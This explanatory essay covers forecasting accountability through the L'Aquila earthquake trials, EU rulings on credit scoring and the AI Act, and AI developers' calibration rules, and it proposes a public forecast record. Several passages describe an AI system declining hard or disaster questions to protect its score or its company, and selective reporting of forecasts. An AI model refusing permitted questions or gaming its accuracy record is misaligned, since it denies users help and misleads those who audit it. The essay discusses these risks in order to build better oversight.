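### The reassurance at L'Aquila

Small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila from January 2009. On 30 March a stronger one, of magnitude 4.1, sent people into the streets, and many spent the night outdoors. The next day the government's Civil Protection Department held a meeting of leading earth scientists and engineers in the city. It lasted about an hour, according to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake* (2013). The experts said that nobody could predict whether or when a strong earthquake would strike. They added that an earthquake like the 1703 disaster was unlikely, and that a series of small shocks does not necessarily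 lead to a large one.

Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, had already recorded a television interview. According to Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter*, he said scientists had told him there was "no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy". Prompted by a journalist, he encouraged people to have a glass of wine. Most seismologists reject the idea that small shocks make a large one less likely by releasing energy.

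Early on 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. Two smaller shocks had struck in the hours before. Witnesses later said that some of the victims would normally have gone outside after such shocks, but had stayed in because of what officials had told them.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six of the experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge found that the experts had made a "superficial, approximate and generic" analysis of the risk, which persuaded people that they would be safe indoors (Cartlidge, 2015, *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*). Many scientists abroad instead described the convictions as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do.

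In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Its judges called the reasoning behind the convictions "uncertain and fallacious", according to *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015). They ruled that the experts were not at fault for saying there was no reason to think the risk had risen. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the court cleared De Bernardinis over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13. Italy's supreme court upheld these verdicts on 20 November 2015.

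One prosecutor had asked the supreme court to reconsider the experts' silence when somebody at the meeting asked about the energy theory and none of them said it was wrong. Another prosecutor argued successfully that only De Bernardinis had reassured the public and that the experts' message was neutral, because they had said the chance of a large earthquake had neither risen nor fallen.

De Bernardinis's mistake was partly one of analysis. He gave a false explanation of the tremors, and people inferred from it that they were not in danger. A rule against giving probabilities would not have stopped him. The experts' refusal to predict did not help residents much. A local councillor thanked the experts because she could now reassure the public.

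The officials could have given a probability. Times Higher Education reports a later calculation that the short-term chance of a strong earthquake was about 0.1%, roughly 100 times the normal level for the region, and argues that people could hardly have found this reassuring. But the 0.1% alone might well have reassured them, because it implies a 99.9% chance of safety. "A hundred times the normal risk" would have sounded far more alarming. Residents needed both figures, along with the magnitude, area and number of days they covered.

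The forecast would not have justified evacuating the city. The earthquake killed 309 of about 72,000 residents, so a 0.1% chance of it gave the average person about a 1 in 230,000 risk of dying. But the risk was higher in fragile buildings, and people living in them might sensibly have followed the local custom of sleeping outdoors after a shock.

To distinguish a 0.1% chance from the normal 0.001%, seismologists would need thousands of similar cases. In 5,000 cases, they would expect about five strong earthquakes at the higher probability, but would have only about a 5% chance of seeing even one at the lower. A court has to ask instead whether the forecasters used the evidence competently and reported it honestly. To answer that, it needs a reliable record of what they said at the time. At the trial, a government lawyer argued that the minutes of the meeting were not valid evidence because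 officials had written them up and signed them only after the earthquake.

The verdicts could still discourage forecasts. After the convictions, a British seismologist predicted that Italian volcanologists would hesitate to say anything if Vesuvius began to rumble. An AI company's lawyers might want its system to decline every question about a disaster. But the courts convicted De Bernardinis for unfounded reassurance, and an honest probability would have been much easier to defend. In *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), the legal scholar Domenico Notaro argues that the supreme court's reasoning pushes officials towards extreme caution about dangers that science cannot rule out. Officials who followed it might raise so many alarms that people stopped listening. Notaro also doubts that criminal law suits failures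 that many people in an organisation share.

### European law on scores about people

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has ruled on companies that shift responsibility to each other. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely a person is to repay a debt and sells this estimate to lenders. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people special rights when a decision with serious effects on them is fully automated. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the lender decided whether to grant the loan.

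The court rejected this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the judges relied on a finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. They also wanted to close a gap in people's rights. The bank does not know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency would not have to explain it if producing the score did not count as a decision. As Ruth Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the legal duties now fall on the agency as well as the lender. The GDPR allows such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, and it requires safeguards.

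This answers part of Véliz's complaint that anyone can make predictions about other people and act on them without liability or regulation. But its effect depends on how strongly a lender must rely on a score before the rule applies. A bank could have an employee approve each refusal and then say that a person had decided, which would help the applicant little if the employee nearly always followed the score.

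A second case concerned what the company has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. The court ruled in February 2025 that the company's explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025).

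The company has to describe which personal data it used and how. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may also be appropriate for the company to say how different data would have changed the result, for example by telling CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If the company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, an authority or court weighs the company's interest against the person's, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

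This kind of explanation may be harder to get from a language model, because the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer. A company could instead change one fact at a time, run the model repeatedly and report how the average probability changed. That would show which facts affected the forecast in this case, but not why they did.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict the risk of a person committing an offence solely from profiling or from an assessment of personality. Its preamble lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of facts officials should not use in this way. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

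The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime. It also generally does not cover programs that predict where crimes will happen, such as those that direct police patrols.

These laws barely cover forecasts of wars or crashes. The GDPR gives rights to people, so a bank cannot use it to challenge a published 12% chance of failure, and neither can depositors who lost money in the resulting run. The company that published the forecast may not have to explain it to them, although it may have to explain a credit score to the person it scored. EU market abuse law forbids spreading false or misleading signals about shares if the person knew, or should have known, that the information was false or misleading. That could cover an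 invented forecast, but an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong would be much harder to punish.

### What AI developers' rules require

AI companies have published rules for how their models should express uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) tells its models to mention uncertainty when it would affect what the user does, and to put a number on it only if they have a sound basis for one. It ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The Brier score puts them in the same order, if a hedged answer means 70% and no answer means 50%:

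| Answer | Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
| Confident (100%) and right | 0 |
| Hedged (70%) and right | 0.09 |
| No answer (50%) | 0.25 |
| Hedged (70%) and wrong | 0.49 |
| Confident (100%) and wrong | 1 |

Whether a model does best by being honest depends on the sizes of the penalties as well as their order, and the Model Spec does not set the sizes. If training penalised a confident mistake only slightly more than a hedged one, a model would do best by always sounding sure.

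Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be calibrated and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also warns that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. This concern resembles the worry about forecasts that change events, but the constitution gives no procedure for handling a forecast that could start a bank run.

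Neither document tells models to avoid forecasting. OpenAI's separate usage policies forbid customers from predicting a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on personal traits or profiling, in wording close to the AI Act's. The companies therefore take roughly the same position as Véliz and EU law, with the strictest rules for predictions about individuals.

The Model Spec and the constitution describe how a model should behave, but neither commits its company to scoring the probabilities that the model gives users. A depositor whose chatbot puts a bank's chance of failing at 12% can't check how often banks have failed when that chatbot gave such a figure. ForecastBench and Metaculus test some models, often inside software built for forecasting, and the results may not apply to the version on the depositor's phone.

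### What a public record would need to contain

For outsiders to check an AI system's forecasts, its developer would have to publish more than an average score. For each forecast, the record should contain:

- the exact question, its deadline and the source that will settle it;
- the probability, the time and the version of the model;
- the information the model had, including any market price;
- a simple comparison, such as how often similar events have happened;
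- who saw the forecast before the outcome, and any known action they took because of it;
- the outcome, as judged by somebody with no stake in it.

The record also has to be complete. Suppose a company makes 200 forecasts of 90% and only half of the events happen. Its Brier score is 0.41, which is very poor. If it publishes only the 100 successes, its published score is 0.01. The record should also include refusals, because a system can improve its average by declining hard questions. An auditor could score each refusal as if the system had given the past frequency of such events.

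If auditors knew who saw a forecast, they could set aside cases like the job applicant's, where the forecast influenced the outcome and a good score doesn't prove skill.

Publishing every forecast immediately could start bank runs. The developer could instead publish a hash of each forecast, a short code that anyone can compute from a text and that changes if the text changes. When the developer releases the forecast a year later, outsiders can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the forecast. The text needs a long random string at the end, because otherwise a reader who knew the question could try every percentage from 0 to 100 until the hash matched.

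Private conversations are harder to record, because they contain people's secrets and the questions in them rarely have clear deadlines. An auditor could put several hundred standard questions a week to the product the public uses and score the answers. This would show whether the system's probabilities deserve any trust, though not what it tells a particular frightened depositor.

A record of forecasts does not itself penalise anyone for a bad one, so customers would have to write penalties into their contracts. A ministry could, for example, withhold part of the fee if the forecasts were no more accurate than past frequencies over a few hundred questions. It should base the fee on questions that its own actions cannot affect, so that the forecasting company has no reason to steer the ministry's decisions.

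Developers could test analysis in a similar way by asking a sample of readers how likely they think an event is after reading a report, then scoring their answers. This would reveal when a report misleads readers even though every sentence in it is true. The comparison with failed banks could mislead readers in this way. Officials might have learned from a survey in L'Aquila on the evening of 31 March 2009 that residents now thought the tremors made them safer.
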